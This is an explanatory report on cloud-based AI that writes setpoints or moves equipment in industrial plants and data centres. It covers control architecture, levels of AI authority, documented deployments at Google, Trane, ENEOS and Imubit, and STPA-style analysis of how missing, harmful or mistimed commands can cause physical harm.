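# Cloud-based AI that controls industrial processes, and why it is hard to audit

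## What does it mean for a cloud AI to control an industrial process?

A cloud AI controls an industrial process when a factory, process plant or large cooling system sends sensor readings to an AI model on remote servers, and the model's output comes back as a command to physical equipment. Google's data-centre cooling is the best-known example. The model usually changes a target, such as the temperature a reactor should hold, and control equipment on the site operates the valves and motors to meet it.

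*From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as still mainly "AI-assisted", meaning that a conventional control system runs the plant while AI inspects products by camera, drafts control programs for engineers or predicts when a machine will need maintenance. A model goes further when its output changes what the plant does, and how much further depends on what stands between the model and the equipment.

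### Sensors, controllers and setpoints

Operational technology (OT) is hardware and software that monitors or changes physical equipment, as opposed to office information technology. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the basic unit of OT, the control loop, in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property, such as temperature, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target value, the setpoint, and computes a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the correction. The sensor then measures how the process responds, and the loop repeats.

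Returning the result to the controller in this way is called feedback, and it lets a simple device correct for disturbances it does not measure. If the cooling water gets warmer in summer, a reactor's temperature rises above the setpoint and the controller opens the coolant valve further, even though no sensor reads the water temperature.

The local controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer. Liu and colleagues explain that most PLCs run in a scan cycle, in which the device reads its inputs, executes its program, writes its outputs and begins again. The timing is predictable, and the program stays the same until an engineer changes it. An auditor can therefore run the program on the recorded inputs and expect to see the recorded outputs, which may not be possible with a remote model.

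Loops can also be nested, with one supplying the setpoint for another. According to NIST, cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. An inner loop might adjust a coolant valve every second to hold a temperature, while an outer loop works out every few minutes what that temperature should be. Remote computing suits the outer loop. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (Ali, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on cloud control, concludes that the cloud suits decisions whose time horizon is longer than the communication and computing time, and that fast stabilisation and emergency stops should be handled on site.

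An invented chemical reactor will serve as the example throughout. A local controller holds the reactor's temperature by adjusting the flow of heating and cooling fluid. Every five minutes, a remote model writes a new temperature setpoint, which must lie between 70 and 90 °C. An independent trip, part of a separate safety instrumented system, shuts the reactor down if the temperature reaches 110 °C. The 70 to 90 °C range limits the setpoint but not the temperature itself, which can overshoot the setpoint if a valve sticks or the reaction speeds up.

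### The layers of a plant

Plants arrange their control equipment in layers, usually described by the Purdue model. The model runs from Level 0, the devices in direct contact with the process, up to Levels 4 and 5, the business networks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, give examples of AI at each layer in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

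| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use from CISA | In the reactor example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models | Thermometer, valves |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help hold a known safe state | The controller that holds the temperature |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control systems and operators' screens | Early detection of equipment faults | The screen that shows temperature and setpoint |
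| 3: site-wide supervision | Manufacturing execution systems; historians, which store past readings | Predictive maintenance, recommendations to operators | The archive of past batches |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate systems | Workflow optimisation, analysis of exported data | The company network |

This table doesn't include a remote model that writes setpoints, though the same guidance discusses "active" AI that influences control directly. The omission makes sense because such a model spans several layers. NIST advises plants to allow connections only between adjacent levels, and in particular to stop Level 4 devices from communicating directly with Levels 2, 1 or 0. A cloud service sits outside even the business network, but its output has to reach Level 1 or 2. NIST's advice comes from the 2023 edition, which it began to revise with its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments*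 (2026).

CISA prefers designs in which the plant pushes data out and no outside system has standing access to the plant. This is enough for monitoring, but control also requires the model's answer to reach the plant. A program on the site can fetch the answer so that outside machines never open a connection, but the answer still enters and changes the process. Hardware that only lets data out would rule out remote control.

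### One decision, step by step

Suppose that at 10:00 the reactor's temperature and its setpoint both stand at 82 °C. One round of control then goes as follows.

1. Sensors measure the temperature, the pressure and the flows.
2. A gateway at the edge of the plant's network adds a time stamp and uploads the readings.
3. The remote service places the request in a queue and runs the model on it (the inference step), which produces a number: 86 °C.
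4. The service returns a command to raise the setpoint to 86 °C.
5. Software on the site, the local command check, accepts, alters or rejects the command.
6. If the command passes, the local controller's setpoint changes from 82 to 86 °C.
7. The controller reduces the cooling, and the reactor slowly warms.
8. At 10:05 the thermometer reads 83.6 °C, and that reading goes into the next upload.

Nearly every step adds delay. Ali and colleagues include sensing, uplink, queueing, computation, downlink and actuation, and express the requirement as a probability: Pr(τ ≤ T) ≥ 1 − ε, where τ is the delay, T the time available and ε the share of late answers that the designer tolerates. The reactor has a T of five minutes, which is generous. But a decision every five minutes makes 288 a day, so even an ε of one in a thousand permits a late answer every three or four days. The plant needs a rule for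 late answers. It can keep the last setpoint for a while or switch to a fallback controller, which is simpler on-site control that takes over when the AI is disconnected, rejected or switched off.

The local command check in step 5 has a detailed counterpart in the German process industry. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in that industry, keeps the traditional layers intact and adds an outside channel for monitoring and optimisation. In *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, Pakala and Diedrich (2024) built a prototype of the return path, based on a draft of NAMUR's recommendation. (Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* reports that the final version is now out.) On-site software first authenticates whoever issued the request and tests the request against logical conditions written by the plant owner.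 It then translates the request into a change to a particular device, checks whether the plant is in a fit state for the change, and checks once more whether the specific change is needed and allowed. If a request involves several changes and any of them is impossible, the software rejects them all. Every request and reply is logged with a time stamp.

Their test case was a single water tank, a problem on the scale of a simulation. When an outside application asks the plant to close the inlet valve, the software allows it only if the water level is above the midpoint between the tank's minimum and maximum thresholds. Such a check can take into account the state of the plant as well as the command, so it can allow a request when the tank is full and refuse the same request when the tank is low. For the reactor, the simplest check would test only whether the requested value is between 70 and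 90 °C.

Step 8 matters as much as step 5. The reading of 83.6 °C is partly a result of the model's earlier output, and the reactor is still on its way to 86 °C when the model runs again. Setpoints that each look reasonable can therefore form a bad sequence, such as one that swings the temperature up and down.

### How much authority the AI has

Vendors and journalists use "AI control" for several arrangements that differ in what the AI's output can do without a person.

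In remote monitoring, the plant sends data out but receives no commands back. NIST notes that monitoring systems generally have no direct connection between sensors and actuators; a person reads the values and acts on them. A wrong output cannot directly move a valve, but it can mislead that person or hide a fault.

In advisory mode, the AI recommends a change and a person decides whether to make it. The reactor's operator would see "86 °C" on a screen and choose whether to enter it. CISA suggests that plants route such recommendations through their existing procedure for approving changes.

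In closed-loop mode, the AI's output goes into the control system without a person approving each change. This differs from NIST's usage, in which any control loop with feedback is closed, including a household thermostat's. CISA advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing both safety and latency. CISA also warns that problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

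An AI can also be part of a safety function, which IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety, defines as one "intended to achieve or maintain a safe state" in respect of a specific hazardous event (quoted in Egawa and Mariani, *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, 2022). In the reactor, this would mean that a model, instead of the fixed threshold at 110 °C, determines whether to trip the plant. ISO's technical report on functional safety, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), distinguishes this use from AI-controlled equipment that conventional safety functions protect. The reactor example is of the protected kind. CISA says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

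The concern about auditing applies fully in closed-loop mode, because commands act on the plant without anyone approving them first. The concern is greater when the AI is part of a safety function, because there may be no further safeguard to catch its errors. It applies partly in advisory mode, which is only as safe as the operator's judgement of each recommendation. If the operator approves everything, the system is closed-loop in practice. Remote monitoring raises questions of confidentiality and network security more than control. The reactor's model has no formal safety function, but poorly chosen setpoints can still bring the process to the trip point more often.

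AI can also shape control by writing the control program. Liu and colleagues proposed a system that does this and tried it on a tabletop model of a sorting line, with three coloured lights in place of the conveyor motor, the sensor and the robot arm. The AI generated and deployed the program, which then ran as ordinary deterministic logic. Although Liu and colleagues advocate putting AI at the core of industrial control, they call direct real-time control by AI "a proposition fraught with risk". Generated programs have their own hazards, but engineers can read and test them before they run.

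### What kind of model, and where it runs

Software that optimises setpoints is much older than the present wave of AI. The established method is model predictive control. At each step the controller uses a model of the process to predict what different sequences of moves would do over the next stretch of time, picks the cheapest sequence that respects the limits, makes only the first move, and then repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. Without the terms for network and security costs, the formulation that Ali and colleagues adapt for cloud control comes to this:

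Minimise the expected total, over steps k = 0 to N, of the cost of missing the target plus the cost of the control move, subject to

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)), with x(k) in X and u(k) in U.

Here x is the state of the process, u the move that the controller chooses, w the disturbances and f the process model, while X and U are the permitted ranges. For the reactor, a very crude f might be

next temperature = current temperature + 0.4 × (setpoint − current temperature),

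which gives the 83.6 °C of the example: 82 + 0.4 × 4. An engineer can read this model. The 0.4 means that the reactor closes 40% of the gap in five minutes, and if deposits on the heat exchanger slow the real plant to 30%, a comparison with the records will show which number is wrong. The limits of 70 and 90 °C stand in the problem as explicit constraints.

A learned model acquires its behaviour from data. A neural network might take in several hundred readings and calculate a setpoint using many thousands of numerical weights, none of which corresponds to anything like the 0.4. Such a model is attractive because it can represent complex, non-linear interactions that simple formulas miss. CISA makes a similar distinction between machine learning and the older statistical models and ladder logic (the rule diagrams in which engineers program PLCs), and its guidance is mainly about machine learning.

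This distinction is less clear in practice. A predictive controller with hundreds of variables is also hard to read, and a readable model can be wrong. Designers can also replace f with a learned model, which makes the predictions opaque but leaves the constraints explicit. An auditor needs to know which parts of the calculation an engineer can check against the plant, and an "AI" label on the product is not enough to determine that.

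A model trained in the cloud does not have to run there. A vendor can install it on the site, and according to CISA, some modern PLCs and edge controllers (small computers near the equipment) already run light pre-trained models. Such a model keeps working when the internet connection fails, and the plant can archive the exact file that produced each command. If the model runs remotely, every decision depends on the connection, and the provider can replace the model between a command at 10:00 and another at 10:05 without changing anything on the site. According to Ali and colleagues, the plant then has to trust cloud providers, software suppliers and model repositories as well as its owner and its own network. Running the model on the site does not make it less opaque, though, and much of the advantage disappears if the vendor installs updates automatically.

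### Why plants want remote AI

The case for remote AI starts with the limits of on-site equipment. Ali and colleagues point out that demand for computing and data management is growing, while many local controllers have limited resources, maintenance capacity and security. A PLC that does its job well may lack the computing power for a large optimisation. Remote servers can run longer predictions and more complex models, and the plant does not have to buy enough hardware for its peak computing load.

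Pooled data is a second attraction. One reactor may foul its heat exchanger in a particular way only once in ten years, too rarely for a model to learn the pattern from that reactor alone. A provider that serves fifty similar reactors might see it several times a year. Central maintenance is also useful, especially to a company without machine-learning staff, because one team at the provider can monitor the models, correct faults and distribute improvements to every site.

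These advantages are real, though the review's support for them is uneven. Ali and colleagues caution that simulation results cannot support the same claims as field trials, and they expect hybrid designs to prevail, with the cloud handling the slower tasks. CISA tells operators to ask first whether an established technique would meet the need, and to ask vendors whether the product can run on site or without a continuous connection. Pooled data and central maintenance benefit advisory mode just as much. Closed-loop mode mainly adds speed and saves labour, since few operators would want to approve 288 setpoints a day for one reactor.

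### Inspecting, validating and bounding

People who object that such a model is a "black box" may want any of three things, and a plant can provide one without the others.

Inspecting a decision means finding out why the system made it. For example, an engineer would establish why the model set a target of 86 °C at 10:00 when the reactor was running steadily at 82 °C. Validating the system means showing, before the model is connected, that its decisions will be good enough. Engineers would show that its setpoints give acceptable product without dangerous heating across the raw materials and equipment conditions it will meet. Bounding the system means guaranteeing that its decisions stay within limits, such as by ensuring that no setpoint below 70 °C or above 90 °C ever reaches the local controller.

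Bounding a model's outputs does not require inspecting the model. A few lines of on-site code can reject a setpoint of 95 °C without any information about how the model chose it. Egawa and Mariani describe design patterns in which a supervisor confines a learned component to a safe subset of actions, or a simpler non-AI function takes over when a monitor detects unsafe conditions. Validation can also proceed without inspection, by testing the model's behaviour in many situations and counting failures. Inspection, in turn, does not provide bounds, since fully explaining one bad setpoint does not limit what the model can choose next. CISA treats it as an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for OT, which is a reason to ask how much bounding and validation can achieve without them. Bounding cannot catch every bad setpoint, because a value within the permitted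 range, such as 88 °C, may suit one batch and ruin the next.

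## Where do such systems already run, and what have they shown?

In 2016, AI recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and by 2018 it was controlling the cooling directly from the cloud. Google's own researchers described each stage at the time, so their accounts are now ten and eight years old. Process plants have since given AI similar control, though their suppliers often don't say where the model runs.

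### Google's data centres, 2016 to 2018

Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers carry away. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first built a system that recommended settings for this equipment. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy its computing equipment uses. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that the recommendations would not break operating limits.

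In a live test, the recommendations cut cooling energy by 40%. The PUE overhead, the part of the ratio above 1, fell by 15%, so a site at 1.20 would have dropped to 1.17. Evans and Gao's graph of one typical day shows PUE dropping when the recommendations start and jumping back when they stop. Weather or new equipment is unlikely to explain such a quick reversal, but one day of data cannot show how much the system saves in a year. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), Lazic and colleagues criticised the 40% claim in 2018 for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

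The operators told DeepMind that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and Google let the software act directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the new arrangement, which ran in several data centres. Every five minutes, the cloud system takes a snapshot of the sensor readings. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use, and the software picks the combination that uses the least energy within a set of safety constraints. It sends those actions to the data centre, where the local control system verifies them and carries them out.

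Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

1. **Uncertainty estimation.** The software calculates its confidence in each possible action and discards actions with low confidence.
2. **Two-layer verification.** The cloud software tests actions against constraints that the operators defined, and the local control system tests them again against its own.
3. **Constant communication** between the cloud and the physical equipment.
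4. **Continuous monitoring** for violations of the safety constraints.
5. **Automatic failover** to a neutral state if the AI does violate them.
6. **Smooth transfer** during a failover, to prevent sudden changes.
7. **Backup rules.** Conventional on-site rules run the cooling when AI control ends.
8. **Human override.** Operators can leave AI control at any time, and their commands take precedence.

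Only the first two safeguards check an action before it takes effect. Most of the others detect problems or return control to something simpler. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the local system rejected an action or how often a failover occurred, so the list describes the design but gives little indication of how much the safeguards were needed.

Google also confined the AI to a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings. It intended to widen the range as the technology matured. For the reactor, this would mean starting with setpoints of 76 to 84 °C and widening the range towards 70 to 90 °C with experience.

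Even so, the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to over 80 million. They compare the results with the sites' own performance before AI control. This is a weaker test than switching the system on and off, because new equipment or a change in the servers' workload could account for part of the difference. The 30% figure is also based on energy per unit of cooling, a different measure from the one used in 2016, so it does not show that direct control saved less than the earlier recommendations.

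### Two commercial buildings

Google and DeepMind later tested a similar system with Trane Technologies, which provides building management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports live experiments on the chiller plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In reinforcement learning, software improves its choices using the results of earlier ones, scored here by energy use.

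Every five minutes, the software considers up to 100,000 combinations of settings, such as water temperatures and numbers of pumps. Ten neural networks each predict the energy use and 24 other quantities that have to stay within limits. Let μ be the average of the ten predictions and σ their standard deviation, which is large when the networks disagree. For a quantity with an upper limit, the software keeps a combination only if

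μ + σ ≤ limit.

When the networks disagree about a prediction, it therefore has to stay further from the limit. Among the remaining combinations, the software usually picks the one with the lowest μ + σ for energy. In 5% of decisions, about 14 a day, it instead tries a promising combination that the networks disagree about, to learn from the result. The team also retrained the networks daily. An engineer can read the limits and the selection rule, but not the networks that supply the predictions.

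Luo and colleagues compared this system with Trane's rule-based controller by alternating the two daily for three months at each site. They left out the two hours after each changeover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling load. The AI used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. This method is much better than Google's comparison with a historical baseline. Trane's controller had been tuned beforehand, so the savings were probably smaller than an average plant would see. But the tests took place between the warm and cool seasons, and the AI saved less in hot weather and under heavy load.

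*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore treats the work as two field experiments rather than a broad and durable rollout. It does not count Google's own data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning without a public primary source. Luo and colleagues call their core reinforcement-learning algorithm "similar" to Google's, but the published description of the Google system would fit predictive control with learned models just as well.

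The 2022 paper is unusual in reporting how well the AI kept within its limits as well as how much it saved. The AI could guarantee that its commands met 59 constraints, but not that later sensor readings would meet another 24. It met those 24 most of the time, about as often as Trane's controller did. Some of the limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the partners revised them. The building's own controller took over if the AI broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permissible action. Trane then had to flip a switch by hand before the AI could resume. Luo and colleagues call the AI an "external agent" and mention cloud-connected building systems, but they do not state where the AI ran.

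One of the system's better ways of saving energy depended on a sensor fault. The temperature sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The AI compensated by setting the chiller to 47 °F, which kept the pipe at 45 °F. If a technician had recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting would have made the supply water too warm until the model adapted.

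Good predictions were not enough for good control either. Trane's controller had rarely varied some settings, so the early networks could predict energy use well while ignoring the proposed actions. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), researchers still rarely connect a model's prediction accuracy to the energy it saves. Some newer evidence comes from a production data centre, where Zhan and colleagues (2025) reported savings of 14 to 21% from reinforcement learning, as cited in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*.

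### A distillation column in Japan

A reinforcement-learning model has controlled two valves on a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi since 2022. Yokogawa, an automation company, supplied the AI. The plant belonged to JSR and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The published accounts come from the companies themselves, except for Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Yokogawa sponsored that article, which covers an ENEOS manager's talk at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference.

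The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Operators had adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Conventional automatic control had not managed this. The model now sets the valves directly, so it has more direct authority over them than the reactor model has over its setpoint.

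The companies gave the model this authority in stages. They trained it on a simulator of the plant and then compared its behaviour with past and live data. If engineers found an action hard to explain, or its energy benefit unclear, they retrained the model. For six months, operators reviewed the model's recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. The model then controlled the column continuously for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022.

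Yokogawa (2022) reports that the products met their standards and that the test required basically no human intervention. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators called several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

After almost a year of further operation, Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS would formally adopt the system, which had used 40% less steam than manual control. A footnote defines the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the 40% is not a saving for the whole plant. Manual control is a fair baseline, since nothing else had worked, but the result does not show that the AI would beat a good automatic controller.

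Yokogawa's accounts of what happened to the model are hard to reconcile. In 2023, the company said the same model had stayed in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown, and cited this as evidence of robustness. Its case study, however, describes a new version, with higher stability, that began operation after a shutdown in April 2022. The two statements may concern different shutdowns. An auditor would have to find out, because a good record for one version does not automatically carry over to the next.

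Rule-based limits constrained the model throughout, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (logic that blocks unsafe operations) stayed active. Operators could return to ordinary control at any time. According to Control Global, ENEOS says the system has run for more than four years without model-related problems. This record is substantial, but it is the customer's own summary, which does not define "model-related problem" or give the number of times operators stepped in.

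It is also unclear whether this system is cloud-based. Yokogawa describes an interface between the model and the plant's control system but does not say where the model ran. In 2023 the company launched a separate service for edge controllers, which shows only that it can install such a model on site.

### Gas processing and refining in 2025 and 2026

Yokogawa (2025) later reported that several AI agents directly control a larger process, acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. This process uses an amine solution to strip gases such as hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's control system so that its existing safety functions would still apply. It claims that the agents cut amine and steam use by 10 to 15% and power use by about 5%. These are the vendor's initial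 results, published without a stated baseline and before the detailed evaluation was complete.

Imubit, a US company that sells AI control to process plants, claims the largest number of installations. In *Customers and results*, it reports over 100 closed-loop controllers. It also calls itself the only commercial supplier of closed-loop reinforcement learning at scale, which seems inconsistent with Yokogawa's business. One named customer, the oil company MOL Group, uses the software to set targets for a catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. An unnamed refinery lets the software change the temperatures of a similar unit every ten minutes, for a claimed gain of $2 million to $4 million a year. The trade magazine PTQ (2025) describes another closed-loop Imubit project at Big West Oil's refinery in Utah.

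Imubit's most detailed result for a named customer comes from Oxbow, which heats petroleum coke in a rotary kiln to purify it. Imubit claims a 1 to 3% higher yield and a 15 to 30% cut in natural gas use. It gives the same ranges for yield across its deployments and for energy wherever energy is the target, so it is unclear how precisely they describe this kiln. Imubit also lists cement among its industries but names no cement plant with a measured result.

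Imubit is more specific than Yokogawa about where its controller runs. Imubit's *How closed-loop AI works in process manufacturing* describes a controller that runs on the customer's premises. After a period in advisory mode, it writes setpoints minute by minute, within limits that plant engineers set. Imubit, the vendor with the most claimed installations, therefore does not depend on a remote model for each decision, although it still retrains its models as conditions change.

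An announced "AI deployment" in refining may also be software that does not control the process. Emerson (2026) announced a successful deployment at Aramco, with prediction accuracy of up to 98.5% in key refinery units, but the software supports refinery planning. An error in it could produce a poor plan but would not directly move any equipment.

| Case | Authority | Where the model ran | Baseline | Who measured | Safety information |
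|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 (Evans and Gao) | Advisory | Not stated | Same site, recommendations off | Google | Predictions checked against operating limits |
| Google, 2018 (Gamble and Gao) | Closed loop | Cloud | Earlier performance | Google | Eight mechanisms, no counts of their use |
| Two buildings (Luo and colleagues) | Closed loop | Not stated | Rule-based control on alternate days | Google, DeepMind and Trane | Compliance with limits |
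| ENEOS column (Yokogawa) | Closed loop, two valves | Not stated | Manual control | Vendor and customer | No model-related problems claimed |
| Fadhili gas plant (Yokogawa) | Closed loop | Not stated | Not stated | Vendor reports initial results | Existing safety functions retained |
| Oxbow kiln (Imubit) | Closed loop | On site, by the vendor's general description | Not stated | Vendor reports results | No safety results |

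Only Google's 2018 system clearly combines closed-loop control with a model in the cloud. The other cases help show what AI can do with industrial equipment, but most cannot show how a plant copes when it loses its connection or the provider replaces the model remotely.

### Language-model agents

These deployments use models built specifically for prediction and control. Language-model agents, which choose and carry out actions using the kind of general model behind chatbots, are at an earlier stage in this field.

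*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes agents that issue control commands. A digital twin, a software counterpart of the physical equipment, sends the agents events from the production process, and they respond with commands in a fixed format. An earlier design could plan a process flexibly but could not react to changes while the process was running. The tests checked whether the new design worked and whether further training on industrial control tasks made the commands more accurate. These tests are a sensible start, but a correctly formatted command can still be dangerous, such as an instruction to set the reactor to 95 °C.

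In both cases of the tabletop sorting trial by Liu and colleagues, the agent that wrote the control program completed every phase without manual help after receiving a detailed task description, which specified even the wiring of each coloured light. In the second case, a separate vision model identified the product type while the program ran, so AI output influenced the sorting even though ordinary logic controlled the actuators. Liu and colleagues warn that invented information and weak reasoning over long tasks could cause control failures or physical accidents.

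Both projects show that such agents can complete set tasks under test conditions. Production use would require different evidence, such as months of operation with worn equipment, faulty sensors and changing raw materials. The ENEOS column has run for that long, but under a specialised model that controls two valves, so its record cannot be used as evidence for a language model.

### Reported gains and missing safety data

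There is fairly good evidence that closed-loop AI can save energy in cooling, mainly from the alternating tests in the two buildings. The claims for process plants are plausible but come largely from vendors and their customers, who have an interest in publishing successes. Safety data are much scarcer. Most accounts describe safeguards, but only Luo and colleagues show how often a system stayed within its limits compared with the controller it replaced.

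None of these accounts reports an accident caused by the AI. This is weak evidence of safety, partly because a plant can correct a bad command, or shut down safely, without publishing anything. The operating records are also too short to judge rare events. If model-related problems at the ENEOS column arose at random, on average once every 16 months, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in four years, so even an accurate record of zero problems could not confidently rule out that rate. Accidents should be much rarer than such problems, so a few years at one column can reveal very little about how often they happen.

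Events that happen more often than accidents would be more informative. A plant could publish how often its local check rejected a command, how often operators took over, and how often the process came close enough to danger to trigger the safety instrumented system, along with the same figures for the controller that the AI replaced. These figures would show a deterioration long before the accident record did.

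## How can a remote AI decision cause physical harm?

A remote model can cause harm by sending a bad command or by failing to send a good one in time. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in control systems, covers both possibilities. The *STPA Handbook* defines an unsafe control action as one that, "in a particular context and worst-case environment, will lead to a hazard", and distinguishes four kinds:

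1. The controller does not give a command that the process needs.
2. The controller gives a command that creates a hazard.
3. The controller gives a suitable command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. A command lasts too long or stops too soon.

According to the handbook, this list is provably complete. The second kind includes commands that are too strong, too weak or in the wrong direction. The fourth applies only to commands that have a duration, such as a setpoint, which the local controller follows until another replaces it.

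The definition includes context because engineers would never build in a command that was always unsafe. In the reactor, 88 °C may be right for one stage of a batch and dangerous in another. Suppose the reaction gives off heat and speeds up as the mixture warms. In the first stage, a raw material flows in slowly. In the second, the reactor stays warm until any remaining material has reacted.

| Kind of unsafe command | Example in the reactor | Possible cause | Possible harm |
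|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The cooling water warms up and the setpoint should fall from 86 to 76 °C, but no command arrives | Lost connection, cloud outage | The reaction gives off heat faster than the cooling removes it |
| Harmful | The model sets 88 °C for an unusually reactive raw material | Faulty sensor, bad update, conflict with another optimiser, tampering | The temperature overshoots 88 °C and heads for the trip at 110 °C |
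| Too early, too late or out of order | The 88 °C meant for the second stage arrives while material is still flowing in | Old readings, a queue at the server | The reaction runs too fast for the cooling |
| Too long or too short | The setpoint stays at 70 °C for most of the first stage | A setpoint that nothing replaces | Unreacted material builds up, then reacts all at once when the reactor warms |

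The last row shows that even a low setpoint can be unsafe. The trip at 110 °C may prevent an accident in all four cases, but the handbook still requires analysts to list these cases because safeguards can fail or be inadequate. Each bad command that heats the reactor to 110 °C also creates another occasion when the trip has to work.

### When a needed command is missing

Some industrial sites routinely lose their connections. *Achieving robust closed-loop control in remote locations with Kelvin’s edge-cloud communication* is a promotional account by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and Kelvin, an automation company that uses AWS servers. It describes remote oil fields where a truck parked in front of a satellite dish can cut the link. Kelvin therefore runs its AI applications on computers at the site, which by default store a month of data for later upload. Conventional programmable logic controllers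 (PLCs) still handle safety-critical control.

If a reactor loses its link to the cloud AI, the local controller holds the last setpoint it received. This does no harm as long as the process needs no change, but that setpoint may have been right only for the conditions at that moment. Switching to a fixed fallback setpoint doesn't solve the problem, because no single value suits every stage of the batch. The danger depends on both when the link fails and how long it stays down.

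Cloud services can also fail while the plant's connection to them works. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a failure in its northern Virginia region that lasted about fourteen and a half hours on 19 and 20 October 2025. The failure began when AWS's software deleted the network address of a database that many other services relied on. Servers that were already running stayed up, but for hours customers could not reliably start new ones. A remote controller could therefore have failed because it could not read its database, even though the server running its model was working.

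AWS restored the database's address in under three hours. Its server-rental service took more than eleven hours longer to recover fully, partly because the backlog overwhelmed one of its systems and AWS had no established procedure for that. A fallback controller that can run a process for only a few minutes would not be enough in an outage like this.

### When the model sends a harmful command

A controller can work exactly as designed and still send a harmful command. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists causes such as missing or inaccurate feedback, wrong information from outside, and conflicting commands from another controller.

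**Faulty sensors.** Suppose the reactor's thermometer sticks at 82 °C while the setpoint is 86 °C. The local controller keeps reducing the cooling because the reading stays below the setpoint, and the real temperature climbs. This can happen without AI. But the model also depends on readings that the local controller never uses, such as an analysis of the raw material. If that analysis is wrong, the model may choose a setpoint of 88 °C for a mixture that needs 76 °C, and the local controller will keep the reactor at 88 °C.

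A model can also mask a sensor error by adapting to it, as the AI in the two commercial buildings did with a chiller's faulty sensor.

The STPA handbook notes that two controllers acting on the same process can respond quickly, but that each may rely on false assumptions about what the other will do. A second optimiser at the plant might save energy by letting the cooling water run warmer while the reactor's model raises the reactor temperature to speed up production. Each change may be acceptable alone, but together they use up the spare cooling capacity that the reactor needs if the reaction speeds up.

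A conflict of this type, though between ordinary programs, started the AWS outage. Several copies of a program were updating network addresses from a series of plans. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, but then ran into long delays. Meanwhile, a second copy applied a newer plan. Because its check was out of date, the first copy then overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The second copy deleted the old plan in a routine clean-up, which left no addresses, and engineers had to repair the damage by hand.

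A setpoint change could be out of date by the time it takes effect. Software might approve a change to 86 °C, but the command could wait in a queue and overwrite the setpoint after another program has lowered it to 76 °C for good reason. Pakala and Diedrich's prototype checks commands locally, and its last test is meant to catch this.

**Faulty updates.** On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the crash happened because the update required the software to read a 21st input, but the software supplied only 20. Earlier tests missed the problem because they accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never had to read it. The program that validated the update wrongly assumed that there would be 21 inputs.

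The update was live for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Techzine's *CrowdStrike licks its wounds after catastrophic update* gives Microsoft's count of 8.5 million affected systems. CrowdStrike had not released the update in stages, but it has since added staged releases and given customers more control over when and where they receive updates. The update contained conventional matching rules, so CrowdStrike's AI models were not at fault.

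A similar mismatch in an AI controller might be harder to notice. If a provider added an input to its model and some plants kept sending the old list, every value after the new input's position could be read as the wrong input. The model might then treat a pressure as a flow rate and still return a believable setpoint, such as 84 °C.

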